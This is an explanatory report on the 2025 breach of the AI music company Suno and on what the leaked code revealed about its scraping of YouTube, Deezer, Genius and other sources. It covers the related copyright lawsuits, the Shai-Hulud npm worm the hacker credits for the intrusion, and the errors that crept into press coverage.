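# The Suno hack reported in July 2026 and the company's response

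## Suno and the dispute over its training data before the leak

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs an AI music generator of the same name. In November 2025 a hacker broke into its systems and took source code and customer records. The breach became public on 15 July 2026, when the technology news site 404 Media, which had received the code from the hacker, published *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. By then the largest record companies had been fighting Suno in court for two years over the music used to train its models. The code was news despite its age because Suno had told the court roughly how much music it had used, but had not said publicly which websites the music came from or how it had collected it.

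### What Suno makes

Suno's program turns a typed description into a complete song, with singing and instruments, in a few seconds. In court papers, Suno gave the example of a user requesting early-1980s "new wave" synth-pop with an upbeat tempo and a somber feel. Users can also supply their own lyrics. In its formal answer to the record companies' complaint, Suno (2024) dated the first test version to July 2023. People first used it through a channel on the chat platform Discord. In December 2023, Suno announced that its tool would become part of Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. By August 2024, more than 10 million people had made music with Suno's tool.

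Two years later the figure was ten times as large, at over 100 million lifetime users, according to Lazarus (2026) in Fortune. That count includes everyone who ever tried the service, so it is a poor guide to monthly use. About 2 million people paid for a subscription. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that annual recurring revenue, meaning what current subscriptions would bring in over a year, had passed $300 million by February 2026. The Statesman put it at $50 million at the start of 2025, so it grew about sixfold in little more than a year.

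On 3 June, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), announced in *The Next Chapter for Suno* that investors led by Bond Capital had put in over $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. According to Lazarus, that valuation was more than double the company's value seven months earlier. The funding came about seven months after the intrusion and six weeks before the public knew of it.

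### How a music model learns

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman explains the decision to model raw sound waves instead of encoding music theory. Suno's model builds a song piece by piece, with each new piece continuing the sound that came before. It therefore has to learn harmony, drum patterns and the human voice from examples, which are its training data.

Suno's model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it by running examples through it and adjusting the values until its predictions fit. Suno told the court that the network had extracted statistical regularities from recordings, such as how the drum beat varies from country to rock to hip-hop, or how a pop song tends to unfold. Learning such patterns reliably takes a great many songs.

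A model trained only on recordings could continue a piece of music but couldn't follow a written request. To connect the word "somber" with a sound, it needs recordings paired with text about them, such as a genre, a mood, or a list of instruments. To sing a verse that wasn't in its training data, it also needs many songs with written lyrics, so that it can learn how text is sung.

The usual way to gather tens of millions of songs is scraping, in which a program visits web pages one after another and saves what it finds. A person could save any one of those files with a few clicks, and a scraper does the same thing millions of times. Many websites forbid scraping in their terms of service.

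Source code is the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do. A scraper's source code normally contains the places it is meant to visit, and programmers also leave comments in it, short notes for colleagues about what a file is for. A finished model contains no readable list of the songs used to train it. Suno stressed in court that its model is not a library of existing recordings, and on that narrow point it was describing how neural networks generally work. Outsiders who want to know what a model learned from have to rely on the company's word, its internal records, or guesses based on the songs it produces.

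### The labels' lawsuit and Suno's admission

On 24 June 2024, labels belonging to Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts and brought a parallel case in New York against Udio, a rival music generator. Their complaint accused both companies of being "deliberately evasive about what exactly" they had copied, 404 Media reported at the time. The labels had no access to the training data, so they entered prompts that combined a decade, a genre and the lyrics of a famous song, then compared the results with their own catalogues. They got 29 outputs in the style of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". They argued that Suno could not have produced such close matches without training on their recordings.

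Suno had a reasonable reply, which was that the test may show that the song was in the training data without showing whose recording it was. A recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the composition, generally held by a publisher, and one in the particular recording, generally held by a label. Spotify lists hundreds of versions of "Johnny B. Goode", and a model could have picked up the rhythm and melody from any of them. The reply is weaker for another of the labels' examples, an output in which a voice imitates the singer Jason Derulo singing his own name in his trademark style. A model is unlikely to have learned that from a cover version, because it is one performer's habit.

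The argument over outputs hardly mattered in the end, because Suno conceded most of the point. In the answer it filed on 1 August 2024, Suno said it was "no secret" that the tens of millions of recordings used to train its model "presumably included" ones the labels owned. In the next sentence, it said that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" that were "accessible on the open Internet", "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like", along with "similarly available text descriptions". 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on ‘Essentially All Music’* made the first half of that sentence famous. The qualification about paywalls and passwords got less attention, but the leaked code later cast doubt on it.

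In a public reply to the lawsuit, Shulman wrote that Suno trained on "medium- and high-quality music we can find on the open internet". He compared the process to a kid learning to write rock songs by listening to rock religiously.

Suno could be so frank about the copying because its defence rests on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A judge weighs what the copying was for, what sort of work was copied, how much the copier took, and how the copying affects the market for the original. Suno argued that its training copies were an intermediate step that no listener hears, and that the songs it generates are new. It cited the decision that let Google copy whole university libraries to build a searchable index of books. It also relied on a peculiarity of the law on recordings, which lets anyone imitate how a recording sounds provided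 they don't reuse the recorded sounds themselves. The labels had expressly declined to claim that Suno's outputs infringed their recordings, and offered the outputs only as evidence of what Suno had trained on.

The labels' strongest argument is probably market harm. They warned in their complaint that machine-made music could flood the market and drown out genuine recordings. A generated song might well replace a recorded one, unlike an index of books, which doesn't replace the books. Suno had anticipated this objection, citing older cases in which courts allowed copying as a step toward a competing product, including one about video games for Sega's console. But those cases concerned software, and it is not obvious how far they extend to music.

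### What the admission left open

Suno's answer is otherwise candid, but it doesn't name any website from which the company took music. The numbered replies describe the origin of the recordings only as "publicly available sources".

The word "accessible" is also ambiguous. A song on YouTube is accessible in the sense that anyone can play it for free, but YouTube does not thereby give the listener a file to keep. Suno's wording would fit a company that had downloaded only the files that websites offer for download, but it would equally fit one that had turned millions of streams into files. In its remark about paywalls and passwords, Suno claimed good conduct but did not say what tools it used or what it did when a site tried to stop them.

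Fair use is a defense to claims over copying, but US law treats getting around a technical lock as a separate violation. In September 2025, the labels added an allegation that Suno had done this with YouTube.

Suno promised that the labels could search its training data during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must show the other its evidence, and they evidently did. By May 2026 Universal and Sony had used audio fingerprinting, which recognises a recording from its sound, to identify 61,026 of their works in the data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*. These matches are far better evidence than what a model produces when prompted for Chuck Berry. But a match shows only that a recording is in the data, not which service it came from, because the same recording is available on many services.

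### The Warner settlement and The Atlantic's databases

On 25 November 2025, the same month as the intrusion, Warner Music Group (2025), one of the three big plaintiffs, announced a partnership with Suno that also settled their litigation. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*, Suno would release licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones, and only paying users would be able to download songs. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listing service, from Warner. The deal was mostly about future models. Because Warner had settled, it no longer had to prove what the old ones were trained on, which left that to Universal and Sony.

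A month before the leak became public, Alex Reisner (2026) described, in *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music*, four collections of songs that circulate among AI developers: one of 12 million tracks, one of 9 million and two of more than 100,000 each. The Atlantic published the article with a tool for searching the collections by artist. Three of the four are lists of links to YouTube or Spotify, and developers download the audio with tools that break those services' terms. Reisner could tie Google and Stability AI to the remaining collection, which comes from the Free Music Archive, but found no record of who had used the others. Engadget's *Investigation by The Atlantic reveals many millions of songs* presented all four as music that companies had used for training, which goes further than Reisner's text. The collections show how easily a developer could get music on this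 scale, but they don't prove that Suno got its music this way. When Reisner asked, Suno's spokesperson would not acknowledge that any specific track was in its training data.

### Timeline

- November 2025: A hacker breaks into Suno's systems. Suno detects the intrusion the same month and decides that it does not have to notify customers individually.
- 25 November 2025: Warner settles with Suno.
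- 3 June 2026: Suno announces its funding round of over $400 million.
- 14 June 2026: The Atlantic publishes its article on the song databases.
- 29 June 2026: Jamendo, a music licensing platform in Luxembourg, sues Suno in the Massachusetts court.
- 15 July 2026: 404 Media reports the hack, about eight months after it happened. Suno confirms the same day that someone breached it in November, as Holt (2026), in *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, notes.
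- 23 July 2026: Varvaris (2026), in *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users*, reports that a dataset from the breach contains more than 55 million unique email addresses.
- 31 August 2026: Jason Isbell, David Lowery and other musicians file a class action over the use of their names and styles, a complaint that does not rest on copyright, according to Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026).
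- Early September 2026: Suno launches its v6 models, which it says it trained on licensed Warner music and its own users' data.
- 18 September 2026: Universal and Sony file a second suit, over 60,202 more recordings by the count in PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They argue that v6 also learned from unlicensed music, by a roundabout route, as Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, reports.
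- 8 November 2026: Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, reports new suits by companies that own rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music.
- 24 and 25 November 2026: Sixteen more musicians and estates, The Chicks among them, join the class action, and a day later the judge denies Suno's motion to dismiss it. Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, takes this as a win for the artists. But the motion was aimed at the earlier complaint and the judge denied it in light of the new one, so the order probably says little about the strength of their claims.

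## How the hacker got in

The only account of how the Suno break-in happened comes from the hacker, who uses the name ellie.191. They told 404 Media that they got in through a single employee, with the help of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that steals developers' login credentials. Suno's statements to the press don't explain how the break-in happened. The hacker's account is plausible, since Shai-Hulud was spreading widely that same week, but nobody else has confirmed it. The account also leaves unclear whether ellie.191 operated Shai-Hulud or only used credentials it had exposed.

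### ellie.191's account

In the account relayed by Music Business Worldwide, ellie.191 used the worm against one Suno employee. The worm collects logins for GitHub, a website where software companies store their source code in folders called repositories, and for cloud services, the rented computers and storage where a company like Suno would normally keep its customer database. According to the security news site CyberInsider, ellie.191 claimed to have then accessed Suno's repositories, internal datasets and customer records.

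The hacker denied having a particular reason for choosing Suno, saying, "I like to hack anything and everything." That may be true. CPO Magazine's *AI Music Generating Platform Suno Data Breach Affects over 55 Million People* notes that Suno has not disclosed any ransom demand. And a campaigner against AI music would probably not have let eight months pass before the code became public.

### How Shai-Hulud spreads

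Programmers build most software partly from packages, pieces of ready-made code that they download from public registries. The largest registry for the programming language JavaScript is npm. A package usually depends on other packages, which the installer fetches automatically, and it may run code on the developer's machine during installation. In a supply-chain attack, someone inserts malicious code into a popular package and can then reach many machines without attacking any of them directly.

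CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes what the worm does. Once on a developer's machine, it searches for keys to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and for GitHub tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. It sends what it finds to the attackers and also posts it in a public GitHub repository. Then it logs in to npm as the developer, adds itself to other packages the developer can publish, and releases the infected versions for others to install.

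A second, more aggressive version appeared in November. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that it ran before the package itself was installed, which greatly widened its reach. It could infect up to 100 of a victim's packages, according to Datadog Security Labs, and if it could neither spread nor send data out, it tried to delete the user's home directory.

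Victims had little chance of noticing the infection. Trigger.dev, a company that makes tools for programmers, wrote in a detailed account of its own case that the installation on its engineer's machine appeared to finish normally. The company never worked out which package had carried the worm. Even a thorough investigation at Suno might have failed to find the infected package, if there was one.

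The public posting matters most for the Suno case, because anyone who came across those repositories could try the credentials in them. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, says that when the worm's second version infected a machine without a GitHub login, it posted the stolen data under an earlier victim's account. A company that searched only its own accounts could therefore wrongly conclude that it had not been infected.

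### Two waves in autumn 2025

The security company Socket disclosed the first wave on 15 September 2025, according to CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). On 23 September, Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, put the wave at over 180 packages in *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), while CISA put it at over 500. The lower figure is probably an older count.

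The second wave came two months later. Attackers uploaded the first infected versions between 21 and 23 November, and researchers reported them on the 24th, according to mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub*. Unit 42 places the first reports in early November, which doesn't match the other accounts. PostHog was an early victim, and its packages carried the worm from 04:11 to 09:30 UTC on 24 November, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*.

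The next day, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre counted almost 500 infected packages in *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). The security company mnemonic counted about 700, but its figure seems to include separate versions of the same package. Unit 42 found more than 25,000 malicious repositories across about 350 GitHub users.

Wiz later gathered over 30,000 repositories of stolen data. Cabra reports in *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* that researchers at the security company Entro traced data from a similarly sized collection to 1,195 organisations, more than half of them technology companies. Cabra describes the victims by industry and doesn't name Suno. This is very weak evidence against the hacker's account, because the researchers could identify the owners of only some of the machines.

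Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports that infections continued for weeks after the main outbreak. Versions of the worm were still circulating almost a year later, when one appeared in the npm package tensorlake (The Hacker News, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm*, 2026).

### The breach date

Have I Been Pwned is a public service that collects breached datasets and lets people check whether their email address is in them. Its entry *Suno* (2026) dates the breach to 25 November 2025, one day after researchers made the second wave public and at most four days after the first infected packages appeared. Warner announced its settlement with Suno the same day, which looks like a coincidence.

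Four days is plenty of time for an attacker to steal a company's code. At Trigger.dev, the worm reached an engineer on the evening of 24 November, and about two hours later an attacker was using the engineer's GitHub account. The attacker copied around 300 repositories in the first half hour. Trigger.dev noticed only when the attacker began wrecking its code on the afternoon of 25 November.

Have I Been Pwned doesn't explain where its date of 25 November comes from, and its description of the breach gives only the month. It could be the day the hacker first got in, the day they copied the customer records, or the date of the newest record. Suno said it had identified the incident in November, so if the hacker got in through the second wave, both the intrusion and Suno's discovery of it fall between 21 and 30 November. That would fit Suno's description of an incident it "quickly contained".

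The dates fit the hacker's account, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The hacker knew when the break-in had happened and could have invented a route using Shai-Hulud, which was widely covered in the security news in late November 2025. The first wave is also possible, since a token stolen in September would still have worked in November if it had not expired and nobody had cancelled it.

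### From one employee to the customer records

If the hacker's account is right, one person's credentials led to two quite different things, source code and customer records.

A developer's GitHub token can open the private repositories that the developer works on, which explains how the hacker reached the source code. Trigger.dev's logs show 669 copying operations through one engineer's account, including copies of infrastructure code and engineering plans. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) describes a similar case that year at the security company CrowdSec, where someone used one stolen token to copy about 170 private repositories through a former employee's account.

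The leaked code shows that the hacker reached Suno's repositories or a copy of them, but not that they used a token to get in. The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024, which is slightly odd because an employee's token would normally give access to current code too. This employee's access may have been narrow, or ellie.191 may have shared only part of what they took.

How the hacker got from there to the customer records can only be inferred. A list of 55 million email addresses is normally kept in a database, and a GitHub token doesn't open a database, so the hacker would have needed some other means of access. Shai-Hulud looks for keys to cloud services, and the employee's machine may have held keys to Suno's. Or the hacker may have found a database password in the copied code, where programmers sometimes leave them. Credentials do survive in unlikely places. Trigger.dev's engineer,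 for example, found the private key to the company's GitHub app in the trash folder of the infected laptop.

The worm gathered keys from files and settings on infected machines, and a Suno employee's cloud key could have leaked this way. IT Voice reports that the security company Check Point examined about 20,000 of the repositories and verified 373 Amazon, 300 Google and 115 Microsoft cloud credentials. Wiz found that the second version's routine for collecting secrets from cloud services never produced any results, apparently because of a bug, but the worm stored the keys from infected machines separately.

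The purchase records from Stripe, Suno's payment processor, could have come from Suno's database or through a separate Stripe key. The dataset contains only tens of thousands of these records, while Suno has about 2 million paying subscribers, so the hacker probably got only part of the company's payment history.

Access to a company's code does not automatically give an attacker its customer data. At Trigger.dev, the attacker had the engineer's GitHub account for 17 hours and never reached the production databases. If one employee's credentials did give access to both at Suno, the barriers between its systems were too weak. Seemant Sehgal, chief executive of the security company BreachLock, raised the same concern in CPO Magazine, pointing to "serious questions about internal segmentation".

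### What Suno and the data confirm

Suno has confirmed that the incident happened in November and involved old source code and some customer information. After TechCrunch reported the size of the breach on 21 July, Suno spokesperson Rachel Racusen again confirmed a November incident and did not dispute the number of users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Five things to know about Suno’s data breach*. A spokesperson later added that Suno had hired an outside expert to audit its initial findings. Suno did not mention a worm, an employee or stolen credentials in any of these statements, as quoted in the press.

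Have I Been Pwned lists the dataset as verified, and CyberInsider explains that the service checks datasets before adding them, so the records are very likely authentic and from Suno. The hacker also gave 404 Media a sample of customers, some of whom confirmed that they had signed up with their phone numbers. Together with the leaked code, this is strong evidence that ellie.191 had been inside Suno's systems or got the material from someone who had. But nobody has reported anything in the records or the code that shows how the hacker got them.

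The claims about the worm and the infected employee therefore rest on the hacker's word. Later articles can make these claims look better supported, but the three described here add no evidence to what the hacker told 404 Media. teiss' *Suno data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users* attributes the breach to the theft of one employee's login credentials and doesn't mention a worm. SC Media's *Suno AI music generator reportedly hacked, source code allegedly reveals data scraping* (2026) mentions only an unnamed supply-chain attack. *Suno Data Breach Investigation*, from Chimicles Schwartz Kriner & Donaldson-Smith, a law firm looking for clients to sue Suno, gives the fullest version, including GitHub tokens and private repositories, but cites only "recent reporting".

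Two customers sued Suno over the breach in July. One complaint calls the "mechanism of the cyberattack" a known risk, but the passages in Complete Music Update's *Two class action lawsuits filed over Suno’s big data breach* (2026) don't identify the mechanism. CPO Magazine called the attack method a mystery, which is consistent with the confirmed facts, but it incorrectly added that Suno had not acknowledged the breach.

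There is some reason to believe the hacker anyway. The records turned out to be real, and ellie.191 had nothing obvious to gain by naming this worm over some other method. But the hacker could also have named a famous worm to hide the real route, such as help from an insider.

### The worm or the credentials it exposed

Shai-Hulud would be a strange way to target one person, though Music Business Worldwide's wording, that ellie.191 got in by "hitting" an employee with it, suggests a targeted attack. The worm infects whoever installs an infected package, so ellie.191 would have had to get one into something that employee was about to install. Wiz also estimates that only 23% of the second wave's infections were on developers' own machines.

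A simpler explanation is that the worm reached the employee by chance and ellie.191 found the credentials afterwards. *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* (Hicks, 25 November 2025) called the public leakage of secrets the biggest risk of the second wave. GitGuardian reported that every repository of stolen data contained at least one GitHub token, though many were duplicates. Wiz found over 500 GitHub usernames and tokens in the data it collected and predicted that attackers would use the stolen credentials for further attacks. Cabra reports that some of the cloud credentials still worked three days after the disclosure. Someone who likes to hack "anything and everything" could have searched the leaked credentials and come across Suno's by accident.

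The history of the worm's code slightly favours this reading. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that what appears to be the complete source code became public only on 12 May 2026, under the name of a group called TeamPCP. In November 2025, an outsider who wanted to run the worm would have had to extract it from an infected package, which was possible but more work than searching GitHub. However, ellie.191 may have belonged to the group behind the worm, whose identity nobody had confirmed when mnemonic published its advisory.

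No published source settles how ellie.191 got the employee's credentials. If they were in a public repository, other people could also have used them, and Suno would have had to look for other intruders.

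## How the story was published and who reported it

About eight months after the break-in, ellie.191 gave Suno source code and a sample of customer records to 404 Media, where journalist Jason Koebler reported the story. Almost everything published about the code is based on 404 Media's article of 15 July 2026. Other outlets added useful context, but several introduced errors, mostly by condensing 404 Media's reporting.

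### What 404 Media checked

The hacker apparently contacted 404 Media first, as MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* reports that ellie.191 "reached out" to the outlet. In the subscribers-only part of the 404 Media podcast episode *Flock is Tracking People, Not Just Cars*, Koebler explained how he learned of the hack.

404 Media had the files and quoted file names, programmers' comments and running totals from them. It was fairly careful about what the files could prove. It wrote that the code "appears to be" from 2023 and 2024 and that it gave the scope of "at least some of the scraping". According to Music Business Worldwide, 404 Media also said it was unclear from the files how Suno had collected music from sites other than YouTube. 404 Media's firmest claim was that the material "confirms" the record companies' allegation that Suno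 ripped songs directly from YouTube.

The customer records were easier to test, because 404 Media could ask the people in them. It reported that the customers who confirmed they had signed up with their phone numbers also said Suno had never told them about a breach. Their confirmation is good evidence that the records are real, since outsiders can't normally tell which phone numbers belong to Suno accounts, but it is weak evidence of how many records there are. 404 Media reported the hacker's figure of hundreds of thousands of customers, and five days later Have I Been Pwned listed more than 55 million email addresses.

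404 Media also asked Suno for comment, and the company confirmed that the incident involved outdated source code, which is the best evidence that the code is genuine. Suno did not call any of the code fake, although it had good reason to if it could. That is some evidence against tampering, though in theory someone could have changed a comment or a total before passing the code on.

### Whether anyone posted the code

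The code has probably never been public. Later articles credit 404 Media for what they report about it and quote only lines that 404 Media had already quoted. Music Business Worldwide repeats the abbreviation "imp" from a list of sources, which is probably a mistake for IMSLP, the International Music Score Library Project. If the files were circulating freely, someone would likely have found something new in them by now, since many musicians and lawyers would want to examine them.

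teiss, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that 404 Media reported on the breach "after the stolen data appeared online". It didn't say where the data had appeared, and no other outlet has reported this. It may have been thinking of the customer records, which did travel further, because Have I Been Pwned obtained its own copy. The Have I Been Pwned entry credits nobody for supplying it, so that copy could have come from a public posting or from a private handover.

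### The first reports

Engadget followed the same day. Holt took the findings about the code from 404 Media and kept its caution, writing that Suno "may have used" proxy services, which make a scraper's requests seem to come from other computers. The most useful addition was a long extract from Suno's statement, including its decision not to notify customers individually. Engadget also put the November date directly under the headline. The article is hardly neutral, describing Suno at the start as an app that "vomits out soulless audio", but it is more accurate than most of the politer articles.

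The Verge's *Suno snatched millions of songs from YouTube, Genius, and Deezer* also credited 404 Media and noted how secretive Suno had been about its training data.

Music Business Worldwide published the fullest retelling and added the most, mainly about the law. The labels want statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving a loss. The law allows up to $150,000 for each work, plus up to $2,500 for each time Suno got around a technical lock. In May, Universal and Sony had asked the court to expand the case from 560 works to all those they had matched in Suno's training data, which would raise the theoretical maximum for the works alone from about $84 million to more than $9 billion. Music Business Worldwide also pointed out that Deezer and Pond5, a stock music library, charge for access, and compared this with Suno's earlier assurance to the court that it had respected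 paywalls.

MusicRadar supplied background on the campaign against Suno, including an open letter from February 2026 that called the company a "brazen 'smash and grab' platform". It quoted Suno on training data but left out the date of the intrusion, the theft of customer records and the company's statement about the breach. 404 Media had described code that appeared to search YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, and MusicRadar went further by saying this suggested that Suno had trained its vocal models on them. That is a reasonable guess about why Suno wanted the recordings, but searching for them does not prove that Suno trained on them.

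### TechRadar and Mixmag

TechRadar's *Suno trained its AI on millions of songs from YouTube Music* and *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer* (Ross, 2026), from the dance-music magazine Mixmag, briefly summarize 404 Media's article and credit it. Neither includes Suno's statement about the breach or gives the date of the intrusion, November 2025.

TechRadar's omissions are worse. It reports that the hacker got source code and "training libraries" but never mentions the customer records. A Suno customer who read only TechRadar would have had no reason to worry about their own data, and would have thought the intrusion was recent because the headline attributes the revelations to a "new hack". The music blog Nialler9 got the date right in a short article the day after 404 Media's report. *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube, Deezer,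 podcasts* reported that the breach "actually happened in November 2025" and that Suno had known about it at the time.

TechRadar also changed 404 Media's "2,013,545 music clips" to the same number of "tracks". The terms aren't interchangeable, since a clip could be a fragment of a song, but the change may be roughly accurate. Another file lists the YouTube Music dataset as 113,879 hours, an average of about three minutes and 24 seconds per clip, which is a normal length for a pop song. However, Suno may have updated the two files at different times.

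The phrase "staggering theft" in TechRadar's headline comes from a single Reddit user, though the headline attributes it to "critics". TechRadar reports that most online commenters were not surprised, and it quotes another Reddit user who wrote that every large language model had done the same. The headline therefore presents the less typical reaction and makes it sound like the judgement of people with some standing in the dispute.

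Ross kept the word "clips" but muddled what the number covers. 404 Media found it in a file about YouTube Music, whereas Ross describes two million clips taken from YouTube Music, podcasts and lyrics sites together. Ross also writes that Suno used all of them for training. The file gives the number Suno had ingested, and according to another comment in the code, "non-music will be filtered out", so some of the clips may never have reached a model. Ross does mention the customers, but in a confusing sentence that seems to suggest the hacker discovered the training data by accessing users' information. The hacker took both the code and the customer records, which were separate.

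Mixmag also shortened "essentially all music files" to "all music files" when quoting Suno's court admission. Ross mostly added industry news, such as that Warner had asked a court that week to dismiss a musicians' union's case over Warner's deal with Suno. Mixmag's Asian site dated Ross's article 19 July, which could make it look like a separate report.

### The turn to the customer records

Coverage focused mainly on copyright for the first few days, until Have I Been Pwned added the customer records to its database on 20 July. TechCrunch reported on the breach the next day. It asked Suno for any notice the company had sent to users and received none, according to Music Business Worldwide, and Shulman did not respond to its request for comment, according to teiss.

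Security news sites then led with the 55 million exposed accounts and treated the scraping as secondary. CyberInsider's *Data breach at AI music service Suno exposed 55 million accounts* credited Have I Been Pwned for the customer records and 404 Media for the findings about the code, which it hedged with words like "reportedly" and "allegedly".

### Errors introduced in retelling

Reports of the hack got the dates wrong more than any other detail. ArtistDirect's *Suno AI Scraped Over Two Million Songs in 2023-24 Hack* (2026) gives the apparent age of the code as the date of the hack in its headline, although the article itself opens with November 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. Its entry on the hack, *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026), is dated 11 July, four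 days before 404 Media published anything, and omits November 2025. The earlier date is almost certainly a database error, not a sign of an earlier report. A customer's lawsuit against Suno also misdates the first public report, placing it on 20 July, when Have I Been Pwned added the records.

404 Media's phrase "decades worth of music" is also easy to misread. It refers to playing time, and the datasets it lists would take about 44 years to play. The record companies had used almost the same words in their complaint to mean famous recordings from many decades. The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno’s AI music was really built* uses both phrases without separating the two meanings. Neither phrase means that Suno, whose first test version dates from 2023, spent decades scraping.

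Some outlets were less cautious than 404 Media, which wrote that the code "suggested" Suno was using proxies from a company called Bright Data to scrape YouTube. The Next Web stated as fact that Suno had used them, and added that the purpose was to "slip past YouTube's defences". The purpose matters in court because the labels accuse Suno of breaking a technical lock. Sending requests through other computers does not by itself break one.

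Cyber Daily's *Suno data breach affecting 55m users* (2026) went further by saying in its headline that Suno had been scraping songs "illegally". No court had ruled the scraping illegal when the article appeared on 22 July. Nine days later, a Munich court ruled that Suno had infringed copyright by training on the repertoire of GEMA, a German collecting society, as Music Business Worldwide reported. But that ruling concerned training, not scraping, and the American case over YouTube was still undecided.

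ArtistDirect's *Suno Hack Exposes Massive Scraping of YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* (2026) contained the error most likely to hurt someone. It reported that Suno had "confirmed that no payment data was compromised". Suno had said only that it had no access to customers' full card numbers in Stripe, and the stolen records included some customers' card types, expiry dates and last four digits. ArtistDirect also presented a reworded version of Suno's remark about outdated code as a direct quotation.

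Translation produced a few more errors. *歌曲生成平台Suno部分源码泄露，被发现全网爬取数百万歌曲训练AI* (2026), published by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (IT Home), describes the stock music libraries as podcast content. It also labels the 17,615 hours listed under Genius as lyrics data. The mistake is understandable because Genius is best known for lyrics, but text isn't measured in hours.

### How many independent sources there are

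404 Media is the only independent source for the contents of the code. Other outlets repeated its findings, but none reports having examined the files, so their articles don't make the findings more reliable. Suno's statement supports 404 Media's report that someone took old source code, but Suno has not confirmed any particular file or figure.

Two organisations separately checked customer records that presumably came from the same theft. 404 Media contacted people in a sample, and Have I Been Pwned examined a much larger dataset and marked it as verified. Suno has also confirmed that the incident involved some customer information. Have I Been Pwned is not a second source for the rest of the story, because its entry does not mention the code and links to 404 Media's article for the account of the breach.

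Universal and Sony are probably best placed to check 404 Media's findings about the code, because they have already searched Suno's training data for their lawsuit.

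## What the leaked code records about scraping

In the leaked code, Suno's programmers noted the playing time of each of nine datasets. The times total 381,813 hours, and about 70% of that audio is under labels that point to YouTube. The programmers wrote these notes for colleagues and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the notes are good evidence of what Suno had collected at the time. But they appear to date from 2023 and 2024 and probably cover only part of the collection.

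### The nine datasets

404 Media found the labels and hours in the comments of a single file. The published comments don't explain the labels, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

| Label in the code | Hours | Share of total | What it probably refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 | 39.9% | Songs from YouTube Music with descriptive tags |
| youtube_music | 113,879 | 29.8% | Songs from YouTube Music |
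| pond5_music | 62,117 | 16.3% | Tracks from Pond5, the stock music library |
| imslp | 19,514 | 5.1% | Recordings from the International Music Score Library Project, a site best known for classical scores |
| genius_hq | 17,615 | 4.6% | Songs paired with lyrics from Genius |
| deezer | 12,287 | 3.2% | Songs or samples from the streaming service Deezer |
| jamendo | 3,726 | 1.0% | A research dataset of tracks from Jamendo |
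| free sound | 410 | 0.1% | Sounds from Freesound, a site where people share short recordings |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 | under 0.1% | Music with lyrics from MuseScore, a program and website for sheet music |
| **Total** | **381,813** | **100%** | |

The total may count some songs twice, because the "ytm_tagged" dataset could be a later version of "youtube_music" with tags added. If every hour of "youtube_music" is also in "ytm_tagged", the total falls from about 43.6 years of playing time to 31 years (267,934 hours), and YouTube's share falls to 57%, which is still the largest of any source.

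The tags are probably descriptions such as genre or mood. The Munich case over GEMA's repertoire gives some idea of how Suno used such text. *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes how Suno linked each audio file to its title, genre and lyrics and trained its model on the resulting bundles. Suno apparently did not dispute most of these facts.

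### How many songs the hours represent

If the 2,013,545 clips counted in the separate "youtube_music" file are the same collection as the 113,879 hours, they average about 3.4 minutes each, the length of a song. At that length, all nine datasets together would hold about 6.75 million tracks. But in a court filing of 1 September 2026, Suno (2026) said its model had learned musical styles from "tens of millions of sound recordings". The 3.4-minute average is rough, since classical pieces often last longer and the sounds on Freesound are mostly shorter. Still, for 381,813 hours to hold even 20 million recordings, they would have to average about 69 seconds, which is too short for a collection made up mostly of songs. The list is therefore probably incomplete.

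Elsewhere in the same filing, however, Suno wrote of "tens of millions of instances of different kinds of recordings", and an instance might be an excerpt, which would reconcile the numbers. Developers often cut long recordings into pieces for training, and the audio on the leaked list would make about 46 million 30-second pieces. Suno's wording also varies between filings. In October it admitted to "millions of sound recordings", according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), and the leaked list would fit that description without being divided into excerpts.

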